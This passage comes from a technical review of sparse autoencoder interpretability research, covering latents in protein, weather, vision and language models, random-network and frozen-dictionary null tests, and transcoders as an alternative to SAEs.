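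The models responded to these directions at much smaller angles than to random ones. In most cases, SAE directions behaved like the random ones, even though the researchers chose latents that were strongly active on the prompt. The results were similar when they chose latents at random or chose ones that respond to the opposite language. The pattern also held when they measured the effect on the model's predicted words instead of its late activations.

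This is evidence that SAE directions are not special to the models, but the results are preliminary and concern early layers. The comparison may also be uneven, because switching from English to Mandarin probably changes many features at once, while a latent may correspond to only one. A weaker response to changing the latent would therefore not be surprising. Larger changes to a latent can have the effect its label suggests.

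### Proteins, DNA and weather

Researchers have also trained SAEs on models whose training data contained no human writing. If readable latents depended on human text, these SAEs should not have any.

ESM-2 is a model of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. It learned by predicting hidden amino acids, much as a language model predicts words. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each layer of the smallest version of ESM-2. To name the latents, they used Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists have marked binding sites, structural motifs and other parts of proteins. They compared the positions where each latent was active with 433 of these annotations and accepted a match if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

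Simon and Zou had to modify F1 because latents were often much narrower than the annotations. One latent fires on only two amino acids in one type of protein domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It never fires anywhere else, so its precision is perfect, but it covers only 1.1% of the annotated positions, so its ordinary F1 score would be 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the latent fired anywhere inside it, which raised the score to 1. This is reasonable for testing whether the latent detects the domain. But the resulting label describes the whole domain, while the latent responds to something more specific that the database doesn't name.

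In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. The latents covered up to 143 concepts, and many latents shared a concept. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, no latent matched a biological concept, although hundreds still detected particular amino acids. The biological matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned.

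A comparison of model sizes supports this. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs trained on the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. SAEs of the same size and sparsity trained on the 8-million-parameter version matched only 72 or 95, depending on the type of SAE. The method and database were the same, so the extra matches must have come from the larger model.

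Across all layers of the small model, fewer than 20% of latents matched an annotation. To describe the others, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet information about proteins that activated a latent to different degrees, then asked it to predict how strongly the latent would respond to new proteins. For 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and real values was 0.72. Claude had access to what biologists had written about each protein, so this test also depended on human categories. Descriptions were about as accurate for latents that matched Swiss-Prot poorly as for those that matched it well.

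Some apparent errors were gaps in the database. One latent fires on a single amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. It was strongly active on one protein for which Swiss-Prot listed no such motif, but another database confirmed it was there. Intervening on latents also worked in a simple case. Collagen-like proteins have the amino acid glycine at every third position, and Simon and Zou found three latents that follow this pattern. Strengthening one of them at a single glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Latents that merely detect glycine affected only the position where the researchers changed them.

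The share of latents that get a name depends heavily on how researchers assign names. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, studied the same small version of ESM-2 but also described latents by the local shape of the protein. They trained a classifier to predict where each latent fires from 44 measurements, including how the chain bends and twists and which amino acids are nearby. They counted a latent as annotated if one of their methods predicted its activity significantly better than it did after they shuffled the active positions. Most latents met this standard, but the predictions were usually poor. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.01.

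| Layer | Latents annotated by any method | Shape matches scoring below 0.3 | Shape matches scoring above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 95% | 2% |
| 4 | 94% | 82% | 6% |
| 6 | 95% | 92% | 2% |

A biologist would learn little from most of these annotations about where a latent fires. The better ones add detail that the databases lack. Four latents in layer 4 match the same domain in the InterPro database, but each fires on a different part of it, such as one group of helices or the links between two groups. Setlur and colleagues could tell the latents apart by shape.

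In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), agents based on GPT-5 wrote a biological description for every one of the 16,384 latents in an SAE for a protein model with 6 billion parameters. This model is much larger than the one Simon and Zou studied, so some of the increase from under 20% to 100% may be real. But an explainer that never declines to answer will reach 100% on any dictionary. *ProtSAE* (2025) also uses human annotations during training, so that latents come to represent known biological concepts. Such a dictionary may be useful to biologists, but its match with their categories is weak evidence about the categories the protein model itself uses.

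Names can also be broadly right but fit less well outside the examples that suggested them. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has a latent associated with prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, ran this latent on all the genomes in its test set. In some genomes it fired cleanly on prophages, while in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained for the task on Evo 2.

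An example further from language is GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, which learned to forecast from 40 years of atmospheric data. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on one of its middle layers. They compared each latent with maps on which volunteers had marked tropical cyclones. The best latent had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. It tracked individual storms, including Hurricane Ida as it reached land. When they strengthened or weakened this latent during a forecast, GraphCast predicted a stronger or weaker storm, and the altered winds and pressures remained physically consistent.

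Two latents followed the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. The model might infer the ice from the weather, but sea ice grows and shrinks every year, so any variable with the right yearly cycle would follow it fairly closely. The researchers also trained an SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its latents had daily and yearly cycles too, because the atmospheric data has them. Most of its strongest latents responded to fixed regions of the globe, while those of the trained model looked much more like weather.

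Some latents in the trained model follow GraphCast's computational grid and often have nothing to do with the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette call these latents spurious because they reflect the model's design instead of the physics. But the grid affects how information moves through GraphCast, so the latents could be useful in its calculations. A researcher who searched only for known weather patterns would have missed them.

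The protein and atmosphere models show that latents can be readable even when neither the model nor the SAE was trained on human text. Biologists named zinc fingers and binding sites because proteins have them, and ESM-2 could learn the same patterns from the sequences. People and models can therefore form similar concepts by learning from the same part of the world. It is harder to judge from these studies how often this happens, because comparing latents with databases and storm maps can only reveal concepts that people already have.

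### Images with and without captions

Vision models let researchers vary the text in the model's training while keeping text out of the SAE's training. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, 2025) compared CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions, with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on each model, using photographs from ImageNet.

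The SAE for CLIP had a latent for Brazil. It responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The most similar latent the researchers found in the SAE for DINOv2 also fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps. CLIP also had a latent for accidents that fired on photographs of crashed cars and planes and on cartoons of crashes. DINOv2 had latents for visual details such as crumpled metal, but none that covered all these pictures.

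This is some of the best evidence for inherited readability. The SAEs had the same design and photographs, so the concept of Brazil probably came from CLIP, which probably learned it from captions. A flag and a pavement are connected mostly because people use the same word for both. The comparison is weaker because Stevens and colleagues chose the examples by hand and because the two models differ in more than their captions, including their training images.

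DINOv2 also has readable latents. One responds to sand, and when the researchers suppressed it, a classifier that read DINOv2's activations relabelled the sandy parts of a picture as earth or water, while labels elsewhere hardly changed. So captions seem to add concepts like countries and accidents to those a model can learn from images alone. But images also reflect human choices, because people decided what to photograph and which pictures to include in ImageNet, and they prefer recognisable objects to random patches of ground.

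### Chess concepts that people lacked

A database of human concepts cannot reveal concepts that nobody has had. Researchers have trained SAEs on models of chess and Othello, but they evaluated the latents against board properties that people had chosen. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues (2023) instead searched for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games.

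The researchers searched for concepts in AlphaZero's activations without using an SAE. They compared continuations that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered before moving, and looked for a direction that separated the two, favouring directions with few nonzero entries. They kept a direction only if it passed two tests. First, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to improve at choosing AlphaZero's moves after training on positions that illustrated the concept. Second, the direction had to be easier to express using activations from AlphaZero's own games than activations from human games, which suggested that the concept was new to people.

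Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better the second time. The sample was small, and practice could explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that a network can have concepts that experts lack and can learn.

The grandmasters learned from examples rather than labels. An explainer model given the same positions would probably have described them in familiar terms, such as "a quiet move that improves a piece", and missed what was new. The study doesn't show how common such concepts are, because its tests discarded any that a weaker program could not learn, which would have removed concepts too complicated to teach.

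### Why predicting text might require human categories

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model is trained to predict human choices. Suppose a character in a novel loses her husband in chapter two, and the author later calls her "the widow". In a similar novel the husband survives, and the author calls her "the wife". If the two cases are equally common, a model that cannot tell them apart will have an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on that word. A model that tracks whether the husband died can bring the loss close to zero. Writers constantly choose words according to distinctions they expect readers to share, so training rewards a model for representing those distinctions.

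This is the main argument for inheritance. If it is right, human categories will appear in any model that predicts text well, whether researchers look for them with SAEs or another method. The argument is most convincing for common categories. If a distinction matters for one word in a million, representing it lowers the average loss by less than a millionth, and a model of limited size may lower its loss more by using the space for something else.

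However, training rewards correct predictions regardless of how the model produces them. The model could have one variable for "widow", or keep a list of living characters and check it when needed. These are different features, but both would give the same loss. Llama, for example, uses the human category of days of the week but places the days around a loop. The inheritance argument also allows for features that people do not have. Predicting text rewards a model for detecting small habits of style that distinguish authors, and most readers have no names for these habits.

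One participant in the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* connects the inheritance of human meanings to the good regulator theorem from control theory. On this view, a model that works well must contain some kind of weak copy of its training data, so it may also inherit the meanings in that data. But it needs to keep only what helps with its task and can lose the rest. The human categories in a corpus therefore don't reliably show which categories a model trained on it has kept.

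Another participant argued that an SAE can be useful even if it divides concepts differently from the model, because researchers may be able to recover the model's own division from its later computation. One of the essay's authors replied that the same is true of individual neurons, which contain everything the model represents and don't introduce reconstruction errors. For this author, the whole purpose of a decomposition is to recover the model's features. The participant accepted the point about neurons but answered that human concepts are much harder to find in them, and compared an SAE to a translation from the model's language. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the model has "red", adding up the effects of the two latents still gives the effect of "red". On this view, knowing which human concepts a model represents would be valuable even without knowing how the model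 structures them. This defence is stronger when researchers only want to know what information a model has, such as whether a request is harmful, than when they want to explain how the model reaches its answer, because an SAE can capture the right information but structure it differently from the model.

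## Tests with random networks and random dictionaries

The comparison of image models with and without captions suggests that some readable latents depend on what a model has learned. A more general test is to train an SAE on the activations of a network with random weights, which has learned no concepts, and count the readable latents. If there are any, their readability must come from the text, the network's architecture, the SAE or the labelling.

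Statisticians call a comparison case like this a null model. If 80% of the latents from a trained network get a good label score but only 10% of those from a random network do, a good score is eight times as likely with training as without it, so it is fairly strong evidence of a learned concept. If 80% of the random network's latents also get a good score, the score is no evidence of a learned concept. The trained network may still have learned the concepts in its labels, but other evidence is needed to show that.

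Researchers can randomise either the language model or the dictionary. A random model has learned no concepts, so its latents can't reflect any. When a random dictionary is applied to a trained model, even arbitrary directions in the model's activations reflect what it learned. Comparing an SAE with a random dictionary tests whether the SAE finds better directions than random selection does.

### Pythia with random weights

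Heap and colleagues randomised Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each.

| Version | Weights of the layers | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the trained scale | Trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the trained scale | Random, with the trained scale |
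| Step 0 | Starting values, before any training | Starting values |
| Noise control | Trained | New random vector at every token |

They trained top-k SAEs on each version, with 64 latents per activation dimension and k = 32. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B both to write the labels and to judge the snippets in the fuzzing test. The score here is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked snippet above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

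In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. Detection gave a similar result. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Neither training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text nor changing the dictionary size altered the pattern.

The noise control shows that the labelling pipeline doesn't give high scores to everything, but it is an easy check to pass. If a word has a new random vector each time it occurs, the activations contain no information about the text, so no label could predict where a latent fires. The random networks' activations do contain such information, because a given word always has the same embedding.

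Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents differed in kind even where the scores did not, so they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. If pₜ is token t's share of a latent's total activation in its strongest examples, the token entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

The entropy is zero if a single token accounts for all of a latent's activation, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained networks, the average entropy rose with depth. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so even in late layers their latents activated mostly on one or a few tokens.

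Some of the latents that Heap and colleagues sampled from Pythia 6.9B illustrate the difference. The random network in these examples kept its trained embeddings.

| Network | Layer | What the examples share | Label, shortened | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16 | The word "record" | Uses of "record" | 0.001 | 0.97 |
| Random | 12 | The word "hand", mostly in "on the other hand" | Body parts or objects held in the hand | 0.03 | 0.92 |
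| Random | 4 | The fragment "scar", as in "Oscar" | Short word fragments | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Trained | 20 | Surnames of actresses | Parts of surnames | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Trained | 28 | Procter & Gamble | Fragments of words | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Noise control | 16 | Nothing obvious | Function words or punctuation | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The label for the "hand" latent gives the wrong meaning for most of its examples, but the latent still scored 0.92 because the label mentions the right word. The latent for Procter & Gamble clearly follows a human concept, but it scored only 0.71 because the explainer did not identify that concept. The score can therefore rank a word detector in a random network above a latent that has learned to recognise a company.

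In the random networks, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens generally had worse labels. The trained network also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels well. This difference is the study's best evidence that training adds readable concepts, and averaging the scores hides it. Heap and colleagues object to using average scores as proof that SAEs find more than a random network contains, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more.

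Token entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction. A latent that fires at random has high entropy, as in the noise control, and a latent for an abstract idea that people nearly always express with one word has low entropy. Many latents in a trained network are also probably word detectors, as Dooms and Wilhelm found in GPT-2, so a random sample may contain few latents that only training could have produced.

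### Why a random network can have sparse structure

An SAE works best on activations that are sums of a few directions. Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true, for how a network with random weights might produce such activations.

One explanation is that random layers preserve sparse structure that is already in their input. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a sparse code, the columns of D are its directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

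Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions and the noise have changed, but the sparse code z is the same, so an SAE may be able to recover it. Text already has such a code, because each position holds exactly one token from a large vocabulary. A random layer gives every token a new direction and keeps the tokens distinct without any training.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In a small example, Heap and colleagues mixed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the result through a random two-layer network with a ReLU. Both the inputs and the outputs lay along separate arms, one for each feature. The outputs had fewer points between the arms than the inputs did, which suggests that the network had sharpened the structure.

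The other explanation is that random layers create sparse structure. To test this, the researchers generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. SAEs could encode the feature data much more sparsely than the noise. After both passed through a random network, the difference was small, so the network made even the noise look fairly sparse. Passing word vectors through a random network also made them easier to encode sparsely.

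Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia. The noise control suggests that the answer differs for reconstruction and labels. Activations in that control also passed through many nonlinear layers, but the resulting labels scored no better than chance. Creating sparsity may help an SAE reconstruct a random network's activations, but readable labels require information about the text, which random layers can preserve but not add.

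### Tests in which training made a difference

Bricken and colleagues had already tried a random network in 2023. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer language model and trained a new SAE. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

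This result agrees with the later study more than the opposite headline conclusions suggest. Random networks gave word detectors in both studies, and Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks in small models. Bricken and colleagues read the latents and noticed that they were only word detectors, which an average score does not reveal. But their judgement was informal, and a one-layer model may not represent larger ones.

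Another test uses a latent's effects on the network's output, which play no part in the SAE's training. Bricken and colleagues gave a language model each latent's label and asked whether the latent makes particular tokens more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This would be a hard test for a random network, because its later layers have not learned which words tend to follow which.

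Karvonen and colleagues (2024), as cited by Heap and colleagues, also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are usually rare. A word like "serendipitous" seldom occurs, so a method for finding rare things in text will tend to find meaningful ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

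The choice of test may matter as much as the subject, because random networks seem to do well on tests that a word detector can pass and badly on tests that require computation. The chess researchers compared latents with properties of the board, and a model that reads a list of moves has to work out where the pieces stand. A random network cannot do this, but it can pass along the identity of the current word. Similarly, when Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of the protein model ESM-2, only latents for single amino acids remained.

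### Recovering known features

Even if a trained model has learned human concepts, an SAE might not find the directions the model uses for them. To check this directly, researchers need data whose features they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

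When all the features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance, but top-k recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7% to 9%. Explained variance therefore did not indicate how many features an SAE had recovered. The SAEs found mainly the most common features.

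The test is harsh because the artificial activations have more active features per dimension than real ones. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n, so K active features of strength 1 create interference of about √(K/n) along any other direction. With 20 features in 100 dimensions, this is 0.45. If every latent pointed exactly along its feature and fired above a value of 1, latents would fire for about ten active features and about 40 inactive ones. In the SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, the interference would be 0.26, and latents would fire for about 80 active features and only five inactive ones.

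However, the artificial features occur independently of one another, and correlated features cause SAEs further problems. The researchers also ran the four types on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 or 0.83 for top-k, depending on k, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the others. But top-k lost its advantage on real activations, where partly random versions of it did nearly as well as the fully trained one.

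### Freezing part of the dictionary

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn only in part:

- A frozen decoder keeps random directions and learns only when to use them.
- A frozen encoder responds to random projections of the activation and learns only its thresholds and the directions it writes.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

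In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the frozen versions reached an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Some latents in the frozen versions had labels such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". The frozen encoder did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The researchers also used two tests that do not depend on labels. In sparse probing, they find the single latent that best separates texts with a given property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and train a classifier on that latent. In causal editing, they transfer latent values from one word to another. For example, after they replace the values for "Paris" with those from "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The best frozen versions scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, while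 a fully trained SAE scored 0.72 on both.

These figures come from different frozen versions, and none of the three did well on everything. The table gives averages over three training runs for SAEs that set the top-k limit across a batch of tokens.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
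| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The researchers made 30 such comparisons for each test, across two models and several types of SAE. Full training was significantly better in 21 of the probing comparisons and 20 of the editing comparisons, so it usually helps. The frozen decoder in the table also used some information from the model, because the researchers drew its directions to match the spread of Gemma's real activations.

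The editing score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the chosen fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The frozen versions scored close to that, but the comparison is not very informative because none of the edits worked well.

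A different weakness of probing is that, among 73,728 latents, some will match a property such as sentiment by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) corrects for this by giving each latent an artificial partner, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the property. Among the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia 70M, 129 predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than their knockoffs by enough to keep the expected false discovery rate at or below 10%. The other 383 may still be meaningful but unrelated to sentiment.

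### What a nearly frozen dictionary can still learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to contain the model's features. They calculate that a given feature has less than a one in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction. This rules out an exact match, but a latent can still move a long way towards a feature.

In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction s is almost at right angles to any given feature f. The direction

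d = 0.8s + 0.6f

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. By chance, the similarity would typically be about 0.02, and even the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal about a feature while staying close to where it started.

The constraint also leaves the encoder free to learn, and the encoder determines where a latent fires, which is what a label describes. A latent could learn to detect Arabic script perfectly while adding a mostly random direction to the reconstruction. Neither the label test nor the probing test uses the decoder's directions, so good results on them do not show that a dictionary can succeed without learning.

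Another experiment partly answers this objection. When the researchers raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, a typical latent could reach a similarity of only 0.31 with a feature. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. A latent's direction can evidently be far from the feature's without lowering these scores much.

Editing may still work because groups of latents act together. Suppose ten latents each point 0.31 along the same feature and 0.95 along different random directions. Their sum points 3.1 along the feature, while the random parts largely cancel and leave a length of about 3.0. The sum has a similarity of 0.72 with the feature, more than twice that of any one latent. An edit that changes many latents at once could therefore use the feature even if no single latent represents it well. This would make the dictionary useful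 as a whole, but it would not justify reading each latent's label as the name of a feature.

The frozen encoder is a cleaner test of the labels because it fixes the pattern each latent responds to. Its lower scores suggest that learning makes latents more readable. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an online post from 2023, similarly reports that learned latents had better label scores than random directions, and that giving the random directions a threshold did not noticeably help. However, the usual scores cannot show that the directions an SAE learns belong to the model.

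### What label scores leave out

Label scores leave out the dictionary's reconstruction error, which has no latents to label. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction lost 21% of the layer's contribution to prediction. With their largest dictionary, the loss was 5.5%. If a variable is hard to express as a few active latents, much of it may end up in this error, where it cannot lower the average label score. The latents may then make the model look more readable than it is.

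Label scores can also stay high when the reconstruction error is large. Heap and colleagues trained a very small SAE on Pythia 1B, with two latents per dimension and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse than their usual SAEs did, but its interpretability scores were similar.

Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter test. A language model would predict every latent's activity from the labels, and researchers would run the original model on those predictions. Mistakes in the labels and gaps in the dictionary would both make the model's output worse. In 2023, the group estimated that a simple version with 100,000 latents would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens.

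Most scores also come from small samples. A sample of 100 latents is about 0.04% of a dictionary for Pythia 6.9B. If one latent in 1,000 represented something that no random network could contain, a sample of 100 would include none of these latents about 90% of the time. Scoring also leaves out latents that fire too rarely to supply enough examples. Korznikov and colleagues, for instance, excluded those active on fewer than one token in a million.

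Weak activations can also make a latent's meaning ambiguous. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a latent whose activations in the top 70% of its range occur on documentation inside Python code, while its weaker activations occur in all sorts of text. To remove this ambiguity, they trained sparse networks whose latents could only be on or off. Average label scores improved, but reconstruction got worse, and some latents fired on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning.

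An ordinary average hides latents like these because it gives every latent the same weight. Suppose 990 latents each fire on one token in 1,000 and score 0.9, while ten latents each fire on half of all tokens and score 0.3. The average score is 0.89. Weighting each latent by how often it fires lowers the average to 0.40, because the ten unreadable latents account for most of the activity.

When Quirke and colleagues weighted their scores in this way, the on-off latents of a model with 135 million parameters were often less readable than ordinary ones. They suggest that removing unreadable information from one place pushes it into another, and that some of it may be impossible to remove entirely. Their evidence is mixed, because the on-off latents still had a better weighted fuzzing score, 0.80 compared with 0.66, in a single run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

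They also tested whether removing more readable latents has a larger effect on the model's predictions. They sorted the latents of one layer by fuzzing score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and removed one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had the same effect, and only the two with very high scores had a larger one. A moderately good label is therefore weak evidence of how much the model relies on a latent.

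The judge adds its own bias because it is a language model trained on human text. As in intruder detection, a latent that follows something real but unfamiliar will probably score no better than one that follows nothing. A researcher who discards low-scoring latents will therefore discard unfamiliar concepts along with noise, and the remaining dictionary will look more human.

### Concepts without existing words

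In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are especially good for discovering unfamiliar concepts. They accept that simpler methods have often done better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or control. But they argue that SAEs have the advantage when researchers want a list of possible concepts, for example to find out what makes people click on a headline.

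Using latents to suggest hypotheses about text is less vulnerable to the failures in the random tests. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, researchers can mark which headlines mention protests and test the idea without the latent. The test works even if the latent misses some of those headlines or doesn't match one of the model's features. However, a claim about how the model works would still need evidence from the model.

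Peng, Movva and colleagues also use "unknown" in a limited sense, for a concept that the researcher could not have specified in advance, even if the concept is familiar. Their example is surprise, which everyone understands but a researcher might not have expected to predict clicks. They define concepts by descriptions in ordinary language, so their method will not report a concept that nobody can describe.

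Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines, and propose creating new words to address it. Some would teach machines precise human concepts, and others would help people refer to machine concepts. A useful word has to be general enough to apply in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information.

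Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. This shows that a new word can have a precise meaning shared by a person and a model. But length and variety are already human concepts, so the work does not show that people can learn a concept that only the model had.

People might learn new words for latents by studying examples, much as grandmasters studied AlphaZero's positions. These words would also need to be tested against a null model, because people could easily learn a word for the latent that fires on "scar" in "Oscar" and use it accurately, even though that latent comes from a random network. The AlphaZero researchers guarded against this problem by first testing each concept on a weaker version of the program.

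## Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE learns from a model's activations at one place, while transcoders and crosscoders use activations from several. A transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output from its input, so learning features that the layer ignores helps it less. If SAEs find human-looking features because they leave out the model's computation, a transcoder should find different ones.

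### Predicting a layer's output from its input

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and contains the neurons. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for one MLP. If the MLP turns an input x into an output y, the transcoder computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ŷ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

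These equations are the same as an SAE's, except that the sum has to match y instead of x. Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² with the same L1 penalty or top-k rule. Each latent therefore pairs an input pattern eᵢ, which makes it fire, with an effect dᵢ on the layer's output.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced this pairing as a way to trace computations through an MLP. With SAEs, the MLP's nonlinear neurons lie between the latents before the layer and the latents after it, so the effect of one latent on another changes with the input. With transcoders, latent i in one layer adds fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · eⱼ) to the input of latent j in a later layer, leaving attention and normalisation aside. The factor dᵢ · eⱼ is the same for every input, and researchers can compute it from the weights.

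In the rectangle network, which computes the perimeter 2w + 2h, an SAE divides the curve of rectangles in its data into stretches such as "tall and narrow". A transcoder avoids this because its target is the perimeter, so it needs only one latent, which reads w + h and writes twice that value. This latent is exact even for rectangles that are not on the curve, and dividing the curve into stretches would not lower the penalty.

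For coloured shapes, the outcome depends on what the layer computes. If the MLP uses colour and ignores shape, a single "red" latent predicts the output, and splitting it into "red square" and "red circle" adds a latent without improving the prediction. But if the MLP processes both and writes the results in orthogonal directions, a compound latent such as "red square" again gets the lower penalty. The critics who proposed the coloured-shapes example think transcoders and crosscoders are a step in the right direction, but they expect the plain versions to have similar problems to SAEs. One of their readers gave the example of a layer that only rotates its input. Any curve in the input reappears in the output, so a transcoder would divide it into segments just as an SAE would.

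A skip connection solves the rotation example. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a learned matrix S that multiplies the input directly:

ŷ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + Sx

Rotation is linear, so the skip connection's matrix S can reproduce it exactly without the latents. The researchers added S because a transcoder with k active latents responds to small changes in its input along at most k directions, while an MLP usually responds along many more. S is not limited to k directions. It also has no latents to label, so readability scores do not cover what it computes.

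### Higher scores and lower loss

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs and skip transcoders on MLPs in four language models, using eight billion tokens for each dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP's output, and the transcoders predicted it. The researchers then used Llama 3.1 70B to label about 500 latents from each dictionary and to do the fuzzing test. They also measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the dictionary's output replaced the MLP's. The table gives results for dictionaries with 32 active latents.

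| Model | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Added loss, SAE | Added loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

It seems unlikely that the skip connection raised the scores by taking over whatever was hard to label, because a plain transcoder on Pythia 160M scored 85.4% without one. But the plain transcoder added 1.23% to the loss, slightly more than the SAE did. With 64 active latents, it added 1.46%, compared with 0.79% for the SAE. So the plain transcoder was more readable than the SAE but a worse substitute for the MLP, and only the skip version was better in both respects.

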